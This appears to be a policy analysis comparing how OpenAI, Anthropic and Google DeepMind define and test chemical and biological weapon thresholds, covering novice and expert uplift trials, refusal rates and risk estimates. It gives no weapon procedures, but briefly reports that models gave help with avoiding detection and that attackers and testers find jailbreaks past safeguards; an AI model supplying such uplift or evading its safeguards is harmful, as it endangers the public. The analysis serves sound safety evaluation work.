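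Models from different developers refuse harmful chemistry questions at very different rates. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, refused 92.7 percent of one set of these questions, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3 percent and one of Alibaba's Qwen models refused 1.3 percent. These models are old now, but the gap shows that a developer can't assume a more capable model will refuse more often, so it has to test refusals in chemistry directly.

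### When biology is a good proxy

Biology is a good proxy for chemistry if models improve in both fields at about the same rate. General progress in reasoning and in reading scientific papers should help with both, and there is some evidence that it does. By July 2025, all the frontier models in the same analysis had clearly beaten the human expert average of 43.3 percent on the WMDP chemistry questions. Anthropic's models had also passed human experts on its main virology test. But models could beat experts on both tests and still be much further ahead in one field.

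More detailed comparisons suggest that some models are stronger in chemistry:

| Measure | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1, from 0 to 4 | 3, 3 and 0 | Median of 2 |
| Amazon study: model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% |
| Amazon study: material uplift | No | No |

The 50-point gap in the Amazon study is large, but different experts graded the two sets of plans, and each class had only one scenario. The high chemistry figure also did not amount to material uplift, perhaps because much of the same chemistry is public and participants could find it with a search engine. Access to the model made no measurable difference to the technical quality of the chemical plans. It did improve practical aspects of the revised plans, such as avoiding detection, but not quite enough to count as material.

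These results show that a model's biology score can be a poor guide to the quality of its chemistry instruction, which is the kind of difference OpenAI's rule would miss. They don't show that any company has misclassified a model.

If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI has to protect against both classes of weapon, even if the model is weaker in chemistry. The rule fails only when a model stays below the threshold in biology but would have crossed it in chemistry. OpenAI already treats its strongest models as High, so for now this is mainly a problem for smaller or more specialised ones. For example, a company might train a small model further on chemical patents to help design better plastics. This could greatly improve the model's chemistry while barely changing its virology score.

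Safety measures could also affect the two scores differently. Anthropic removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, and it says this somewhat reduced the capabilities it measured for Opus 4.6. If a developer filters out mostly biological material, the model's biology scores will fall, but its chemistry ability may not. Biological tests would then be least reliable as a proxy for chemical ability in the models the developer had tried hardest to make safe.

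An automated chemistry test would catch many of these cases. Developers can run the 408 WMDP chemistry questions on every model and bring in chemical weapons specialists when a model's chemistry score is unusually high relative to its biology score. The questions measure only knowledge, so a high score should lead to an investigation rather than decide the model's classification.

OpenAI and Anthropic could then each keep one threshold for beginners' use of known chemical and biological weapons, apply the same safeguards to both, and publish a result for each. For novel weapons, Anthropic would need either to set a separate standard of harm for chemical weapons, perhaps in the thousands of deaths, or to state that the threshold covers only biological weapons. Google DeepMind could state which chemical scenarios belong under its lower, tracked level.

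## Who counts as a novice, and how much help is too much?

OpenAI and Anthropic define a novice by what the person knows. Google DeepMind does not define a novice and bases its threshold on an attacker's resources. None of the three companies' frameworks sets a numerical limit on how much help is too much. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless treated models as past their novice thresholds because they could not rule out that the models had crossed them. Google DeepMind had not done so for any model by July 2026.

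### The three definitions

OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's assistance with the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The help must enable them to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

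Google's critical level applies to a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI. Google doesn't define "low to medium resourced", even in its glossary.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Basic background in a relevant field | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated |
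| Resources | Not stated | Not stated | Low to medium |
| Stage of the task | Creating the weapon | Creating or obtaining it, and deploying it | Developing, preparing or carrying out an attack |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe, with no number |

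Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which stage of an attack it helps with. A model that helps people make a weapon but not deploy it could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. A model that only helps people use a stolen weapon would fall outside OpenAI's threshold, because it didn't help create one. It could still reach Google's, which covers every stage of an attack.

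Anthropic's policy gives no baseline for its novice threshold. It mentions the best AI models of 2023, but only as an example for the threshold on novel weapons. In its experiments with novices, Anthropic compares Claude with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

OpenAI's 2023 beta gave an introductory biology course as an example of basic training. The current version gives no example, so it is unclear whether one course is still enough. OpenAI also dropped the beta's rule that a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. Such a model would presumably now count as High, since it could also guide a biology graduate, but helping complete beginners would no longer make it Critical.

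### Three people, three answers

Consider a biology graduate with little money, a well-funded group without any scientists, and an experienced chemist who turns to biology. The definitions apply to them as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate with little money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded group without scientists | No | No | Only if its funds count as "medium" |
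| Chemist working on biology | Probably | Probably | Yes, if her resources are limited |

The group has no technical background, so it is not a novice under OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition. Google's might include it, but nobody outside Google can tell whether a group with a million dollars has "medium" resources.

The chemist, who has laboratory experience but not in biology, is harder to classify. OpenAI requires a "relevant" background, and chemistry probably qualifies because OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category. Anthropic requires only a technical background. It is less clear whether "basic" sets a minimum or a maximum. If it is a maximum, she counts as a novice if she is trying to make a biological weapon, but not if she is trying to make a chemical one.

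Skill and resources are different, although one can sometimes replace the other. Money pays for equipment, materials, premises and the time to keep trying, while skill means knowing how to use them and noticing when something has gone wrong. A rich group can hire a biologist, but each recruit adds to the risk that someone might go to the police.

An AI model mostly replaces skill, which is the main thing the group without scientists lacks. That group may therefore gain more from a model than the graduate, who still has no laboratory. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions describe the graduate but not the group.

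This gap is smaller than it looks, because a threshold classifies the model, not the person using it. A model that could teach laboratory work to a group of non-scientists could almost certainly teach it to a biology graduate too, and helping the graduate would be enough to cross the threshold. The gap matters for help that only people with money can use, such as advice on managing hired staff or running automated equipment. Tests with science students without money wouldn't show how useful that help is.

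Google's level, by contrast, applies to low-resourced actors, so it covers some experts as well as novices. A highly skilled virologist on an ordinary salary, for example, counts as a low-resourced actor.

### Trials with novices

If researchers randomly choose which novices may use AI, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. Both groups normally have the internet, so the group without AI is close to Google's baseline and roughly matches OpenAI's, although the web had more tutorials in 2025 than in 2021.

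The main trials differ a great deal in size and in what they asked people to do:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | Did well | Did well, no sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very few | Written plan, up to two days | 25% average grade | 63% average grade |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Biology questions and computer tasks | About 5% correct | About 17% correct |
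| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon, and graders also found far fewer critical failures in the plans of those who used Claude. Anthropic contrasts this with a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between AI users and people with only the internet. It attributes the change to better models.

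However, a grade of 63 percent does not mean a 63 percent chance of success. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Sample size is another weakness. Zhang, Knight and their co-authors, who ran the computer-based trial, describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small and give 8 to 10 participants as an example.

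Amazon's later and much larger planning study, by contrast, found less uplift for biological weapons than for any other class. The two studies used different models, participants and grading rules, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that generalising from one planning trial is risky.

#### The computer-based trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could switch freely between models from several companies. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

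Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, an increase of about 3.4 times. The team describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones).

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on some tests. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while expert virologists scored 22 percent. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent without AI and 41 percent with it, while experts scored 31 percent. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, 33 percent to 25 percent.

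The participants behind these figures were not novices in OpenAI's or Anthropic's sense. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, answered the written questions, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who did the computer tasks, had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Without AI, a biology graduate would probably have scored higher than a philosopher, leaving less room for improvement.

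AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology exercise. Participants without AI scored 58 percent and those with it scored 53 percent, a gap that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for this exercise, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding the right source, which is help a good librarian could also have given.

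The team also reports that 89.6 percent of AI users did not indicate any trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about the stronger protections that a threshold triggers, because only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections.

#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. Anthropic had announced that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio through the Forum.

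From June to August 2025, 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI. They had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

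The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

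The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and the AI users succeeded about six days earlier. The gap in success rates was just short of statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 times, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.6 times.

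The trial's participants were somewhat less skilled than the novice OpenAI or Anthropic describes. About 82 percent were in science or technology, but most were still undergraduates, and the team excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques. That rule might have excluded a biology graduate who had taken several laboratory courses, though it could have admitted the chemist from the example above.

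The trial did not test the effect of limited resources, because every participant had a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a low-resourced attacker would first have to find. If lack of money would stop such an attacker anyway, AI would matter less in reality than in the trial.

### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

The same generation of AI models tripled novices' scores on written tasks but made no measurable difference to how many finished the laboratory work. This is partly because experts write the test questions, so the questions already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to decide which details to tell the model, and may not know what to ask.

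Novices also find it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 49 percent, almost twice as much as novices using AI, so the novices must often have rejected or garbled correct answers. They were overconfident too, which can waste a week of work in a laboratory. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time.

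The models' mistakes matter more when somebody has to act on them. In the laboratory trial, the AI often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended unsuitable materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than other participants, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph, so the models often had only a beginner's description of the problem. AI users also lost some faith in the tool between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

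Hands-on skill was less of an obstacle in the cell-growing task than the researchers had expected. More than half of the people without AI managed it. Everyone also did surprisingly well in Anthropic's small 2024 trial. This makes AI look less useful, because people who can already do the work have less to gain from it. But it also means that lack of laboratory experience protects the public less than many specialists had assumed.

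Laboratory trials can also understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because users will become more skilled and developers will connect models to better tools. The newest models in their trial came out in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 56 percent in virology troubleshooting, about twice what novices with the 2025 models achieved on a similar test. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with a model from late 2026, so it is unclear how much this improvement would help a novice in the laboratory.

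A low score on a written test is fairly reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the answers can hardly teach them. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, and a trial with people is needed to find out whether novices can use it.

### How much help is too much?

Even a perfect trial would not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, because "meaningful" and "significantly" have no agreed size. The results above can look similar or very different depending on the measure. Accuracy in the computer-based trial rose from 5 to 17 percent, and success in the cell-growing task rose from 55 to 69 percent. The gains are similar in percentage points, at 12 and about 14, but the first is more than a tripling and the second is an increase of a quarter.

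A ratio exaggerates small changes to tiny chances. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million has tripled it, and hardly anyone would call that meaningful help. How well people do without AI also limits how high the ratio can go. In Anthropic's planning trial, the internet-only group averaged 25 percent, so even a perfect plan could have scored at most four times as much.

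Small gains can also compound over a long project. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one, which gives about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. If AI raises each chance by a quarter, to 62.5 percent, the overall chance roughly triples, to about 9.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, someone who fails at one step is likely to struggle with the next, so the real gain is probably smaller. Too few participants finished the laboratory trial to show which effect is stronger.

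Google words its definition in terms of the resulting harm, so it doesn't have to choose between ratios and percentage points. But estimating that harm takes several more guesses, including how many people would attempt an attack and how many victims each attack would have. In the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google says it based its estimates on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve most attention.

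A developer can still set a numerical threshold in advance, as Anthropic did for Opus 4 and Amazon's team did for its study. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but it is useful because the company can't change it after seeing the result.

### When the companies treated the threshold as reached

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Besides the planning trial, the tests in the model's system card include questioning by experts, virology problems and a test of whether the model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic concluded from the tests that it could not rule out significant help to novices, but it did not claim to have shown such help.

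OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product had reached the threshold. It gave the same reason for Astra in September 2026.

The laboratory trial began about a month after Anthropic's decision and included Claude Opus 4, so it is a partial check on that decision. AI users were no more likely to finish, which would count against the classification if it required proof of significant help. But Anthropic acted as a precaution because it couldn't rule out such help, and that still looks reasonable, since the trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success, which would be significant.

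Google reached a different conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model of the same generation. The MIT AI Agent Index, which collects safety information about AI products, quotes Google's finding that the model produced detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. But Google also found that no Gemini model of the time "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages", so it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level. In July 2026 Helen King of Google DeepMind told Axios that none of the company's models had yet reached that level.

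The companies' different conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more likely to reflect different burdens of proof than a real difference in danger. Participants in both of the 2026 trials had access to models from all three companies, and neither trial found that one company's models gave novices much more help than another's. Anthropic and OpenAI treated a model as past the threshold when they couldn't show that it was below. Google seems to have wanted evidence that a model would reliably get people through the hardest stages. When results are as uncertain as those from 2025 and 2026, where a company places the burden of proof can matter more than how it defines a novice.

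## Who counts as an expert, and what help to experts is covered?

OpenAI and Anthropic cover help to experts only if it could lead to a new and extremely destructive weapon. Neither has a threshold for helping trained people make existing kinds of weapon, although OpenAI had one in 2023 and Anthropic had one for state programmes in 2025. Google DeepMind set a separate level for experts in 2024, but now bases its level on an attacker's resources. Anthropic judged every model it assessed between February and September 2026 to be below its expert threshold, but it grew less certain about the strongest ones.

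### Who the experts are

The companies have used the word for very different people:

| Framework | The expert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Someone already expert in an advanced field related to these weapons |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Someone with a PhD or more |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "An expert", without a definition |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Expert teams in state programmes with moderate resources |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Teams with moderate resources and expert backing |
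| Anthropic, since May 2026 | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the model would replace |

A virologist who finished her PhD at a leading university last year would have counted as an expert under Google DeepMind's 2024 definition, and OpenAI would almost certainly count her as one too. Under Anthropic's current threshold, she belongs to a team that still lacks the crucial expertise. A model reaches that threshold only if it can supply what she doesn't know, which is much harder than being useful to her.

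### What OpenAI dropped

In 2023 OpenAI had a risk level for each kind of help a model might give experts. A model was rated Medium if it could help them with a known weapon, High if it could help with a new one, and Critical if it could help with a highly dangerous new one. In 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview, an early reasoning model, Medium after finding it more useful than a search engine to trained experts planning an attack.

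In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept only the Critical level for experts. Dropping Medium didn't affect releases, because OpenAI could release Medium models anyway. Removing experts from the High level mattered more, because a model that helped an expert develop even a weak new threat had previously needed stronger protections before release. OpenAI had explained in 2023 that vaccines and other defences against new threats are much weaker or don't exist, and that a weak new threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, a warning it gave up when it changed the threshold.

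A model can also reach the Critical level without helping an expert. It does so if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete all the work on a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. Regulated threats include known ones, so a model's classification can change abruptly. A model that helps a biologist with nearly every step of making a known agent crosses no threshold for help to experts, but if it can do every step without the biologist, it is Critical and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate protections.

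### From state programmes to a missing specialist

Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold, in force from March 2025, concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. The Carnegie Endowment's list of proposed "tripwires" for dangerous AI abilities (2024) similarly includes help that would let such a programme deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic gave three examples of help that would count: designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. The second and third could apply to known weapons. Anthropic expected to require a higher level of protection, ASL-4, for a model that crossed this threshold, but had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

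In February 2026 Anthropic limited its expert threshold to novel weapons, and in May it changed the threshold again:

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help required | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who receives it | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team |
| Part of the work | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment |
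| Damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic explains the new wording in footnotes. Its example of a "well-resourced" programme is one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. It chose this example because it wants to consider teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble, which excludes both a lone graduate and a superpower with thousands of scientists.

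The number of specialists matters because it determines how hard they are to recruit. If 50,000 people had the necessary skill, a team with millions of dollars could probably hire one, and a model with the same skill would remove only a small obstacle. Anthropic suggests the actual number is in the hundreds.

The 2023 baseline keeps the threshold from shifting as models improve. Suppose last year's model could already do half of the specialist's work, and a new model can do all of it. With the 2023 baseline, Anthropic would count all of that work toward the threshold. If it compared the new model with last year's instead, it could count only the added half, and a series of such steps might replace the specialist without any single model crossing the threshold.

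The new wording covers fewer kinds of help. If a team already has a world-leading specialist and a model cuts its work from six years to two, that help is significant, but the new wording doesn't cover it because the model hasn't replaced anybody. It also doesn't cover a model that gives a team with no specialist most of the missing expertise but can't tell a workable design from an unworkable one, because the team would still have to recruit someone.

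In terms of damage, the new wording is broader, because a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 now qualifies.

In his review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Zvi Mowshowitz says it is reasonable to treat replacing scarce experts as the main scenario, but he worries about Anthropic considering only that scenario. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

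The timing makes this a fair concern. The new wording took effect on 26 May 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording it had just replaced. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its models may significantly uplift the relevant attackers, but says they do not meet the new threshold. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing a verdict under both wordings.

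### What happened to Google DeepMind's expert level

In 2024 Google DeepMind set a Critical Capability Level for models that significantly enable an expert to develop new biological threats that "could result in an incident of high severity". It reasoned that very few biological agents can do exceptional harm, and that finding ways to enhance them, or finding new agents as harmful, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. The mention of accidents is unusual, and it means that a model could be dangerous even when used by a well-meaning researcher, who might create something harmful and lose control of it.

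Google DeepMind dropped its expert level in February 2025, when it moved to a single level for all four weapon classes. That level depends on an attacker's resources, so it covers help to a virologist working alone but probably not help to the same virologist in a very well-funded state laboratory.

### Which combinations each framework covers

The thresholds combine an actor with a type of threat. The table shows the main combinations for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds for known and novel weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

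**Coverage by actor and threat, December 2026 (author's analysis)**

| Actor and threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known weapon | Yes, High | Yes, CB-1 | Yes, if the harm is great enough |
| Novice, novel weapon | Not named, but the model would probably be Critical | Not named, but the model would probably reach CB-2 | Yes, if the harm is great enough |
| Expert, known weapon | No | No | Yes, if resources are low to medium |
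| Expert, novel weapon with limited effects | Probably not | No | Yes, if resources are low to medium and the harm is great enough |
| Expert, novel weapon of pandemic scale | Yes, Critical | Only if the model replaces a world-leading specialist | Yes, if resources are low to medium |
| State programme, known weapon | No | No, though CBRN-4 covered some cases until February 2026 | Probably not |
| State programme, novel weapon of pandemic scale | Yes, Critical | Only if the programme lacks such a specialist | Probably not |

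The gap in the second row is smaller than it seems, because a model that could guide a beginner to a new pandemic agent could do the same for an expert and would cross the expert thresholds anyway. Anthropic also considered this case directly in February 2026 and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give novices enough help to develop novel weapons.

The largest gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coverage is help to experts working on known weapons. This gap has limited consequences for the companies' best models, which have safeguards because of the novice thresholds. Those safeguards apply to every ordinary user, so an expert who asks about a known weapon should face the same classifiers as a beginner.

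The gap matters more for a model that is useful only to experts. A specialised model might produce designs that save a trained biologist months of work but are almost useless to a novice. In that case, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's weapons thresholds would require stronger protections.

It also affects how strong the safeguards need to be. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individuals and relatively small teams, and against opportunistic theft of the model's weights. For novel weapons, it recommends protections that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers could not reliably defeat, probably with security around the fourth level of RAND's scale. The safeguards recommended for known weapons are therefore not meant to stop a well-funded team seeking help with one.

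Such a team might well get past the safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that, according to the August Risk Report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic also concentrates on jailbreaks that keep working over a long project, but Mowshowitz points out that an attacker may be stuck on a single problem, which one conversation could solve.

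### Why the companies accept the gap

In 2023, OpenAI let models that helped experts with known weapons count as only Medium risk. It said the risk was limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". In other words, a model adds little to what experts can do, and they would risk their reputations by misusing it.

Anthropic makes the first of these arguments in its August 2026 report. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced attackers could already make known weapons, so AI would not add much to their abilities. He mostly rejects the distinction, writing that a group Anthropic defines as well-resourced can probably make these weapons, but that making the task a lot easier still matters.

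Past cases give some support to both sides. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If that is right, the attacker needed no help from a model, which fits the companies' argument, but the risk to his reputation didn't deter him. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A model that could explain those failures might have made a large difference to a group that already looked well-resourced.

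The size of the help matters too. Mowshowitz says he would not worry much about an uplift of 1.42 times, a figure Anthropic cites from a study of 2025 models, because AI will speed up almost all intellectual work. He would worry about a roughly tenfold acceleration, and even more about AI letting people do things they could not do before.

This suggests a better argument for the gap than either company offers. Almost any model that is good at biology will save biologists time, including on work that could be misused. A threshold for any meaningful help to experts would cover nearly every strong scientific model and do little to help a company identify the dangerous ones. But this is only a reason to set the threshold high. Anthropic's old reference to "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one way to do that, and a company could make it more exact by specifying how much acceleration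 counts, such as tenfold.

### How Anthropic tests for expert uplift

Anthropic has to find out whether a model could help people who already know a great deal, without letting anyone develop a weapon. For Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had experts question the model, and it used tests of creative biology and short computational biology tasks. Its policy at the time required it to confirm that a model did not need ASL-4 protections before releasing it under ASL-3.

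By April 2026, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview included two trials of written work, one on virology protocols and the other on catastrophic biological scenarios. Most of the evidence came from people, and Anthropic lists only one automated test relevant to novel weapons in the contents of the model's system card.

*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the card, reports that the model could save "even experts substantial time". According to its *Section 2*, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and called it a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. In the virology trial, the protocols still had 4.3 critical failures on average. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold because the model judged scientific strategy poorly, had trouble telling workable approaches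 from unworkable ones, and tended to prefer complicated solutions to practical ones.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on each of the main models that followed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Novel-weapons threshold | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reached | Risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not reached | Weak scientific judgement |
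| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not reached | Much less clear than for earlier models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not reached | No added risk beyond Mythos 5 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reached | Some uncertainty |

Mythos 5 was a close case. In one tabletop study, teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. This resembles the situation Anthropic's threshold describes, in which a model makes up for a missing specialist. But a tabletop study produces only plans, and ordinary specialists are more common than the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind. Mowshowitz thought the tests showed a good deal of uplift, and that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" by stressing the model's poor strategic judgement. He added that an attacker might need a particular fact or technique rather than a strategy.

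For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" and concludes that the model does not reach it. Most of the specialists who put questions to the model thought it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some considered it as good as a knowledgeable specialist, but none thought it matched a world-leading expert.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but objected that the verdict depended too much on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model's ability. Anthropic gave the model a budget of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The human participants could spend two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars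 at the wages Anthropic pays such scientists. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic had reported no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to examine other risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not demanded one for the August report.

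The August report also covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation but has no plans to release it. The Next Web adds that Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. The evidence about expert uplift may therefore be most limited for the most capable model, although far fewer people can use it.

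### What OpenAI's tests can show

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, not Critical. It considers two of the four tests behind that decision nearly saturated. A saturated test can confirm that a model has reached High, but it can't show how far it is from Critical. A model that answers every question about troubleshooting known procedures might or might not be able to help an expert invent something new.

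OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper investigation when automated tests suggest that a model is nearing Critical, and OpenAI says such decisions reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI publishes no biology score that would require an investigation. In cybersecurity, it slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. If OpenAI used that standard for biology, it would need evidence that a model could not help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, which the tests for High don't provide.

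Google DeepMind has no separate expert level, so its verdicts don't distinguish help to experts from help to novices.

### From capability to likelihood

Anthropic's August report also estimates how likely a catastrophe with a novel weapon is. According to Webull, Anthropic rated this risk as low, again with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz sets out the estimates behind the rating, which break the catastrophe into three steps:

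1. Each potential attacker has a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting to develop such a weapon.
2. Each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of succeeding.
3. If it succeeds, the chance that somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident is 5 to 20 percent per decade.

Multiplying these ranges gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single attacker. Mowshowitz quotes overall estimates ten times as high, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten potential attackers. With thirty, the upper estimate would rise to about 1 in 17.

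Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He also notes that the second number depends on how much AI helps. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 3 to 9 percent, the overall risk triples, and both percentages are within Anthropic's range.

Even a "low" risk can have a high expected cost. A 1 in 50 chance per decade is about 0.2 percent a year. Multiplying that by the $13.8 trillion in lost output that Anthropic cites for COVID-19 gives an expected loss of roughly $28 billion a year. Only part of that would be due to AI, but the figure would be higher for a weapon worse than COVID-19.

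There is little real-world evidence to check these estimates against. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says it found cases of biological misuse, but none involving its Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring, although skilled attackers are the most likely to escape notice.

### When judgement replaces measurement

In tests on known weapons, specialists can mark a model's advice as right or wrong because they know how the procedures work. They have no established procedure to check against for a novel weapon, and the only sure way to find out whether a new design works would be to make it. It also becomes harder to find people who can spot a model's mistakes as the model improves.

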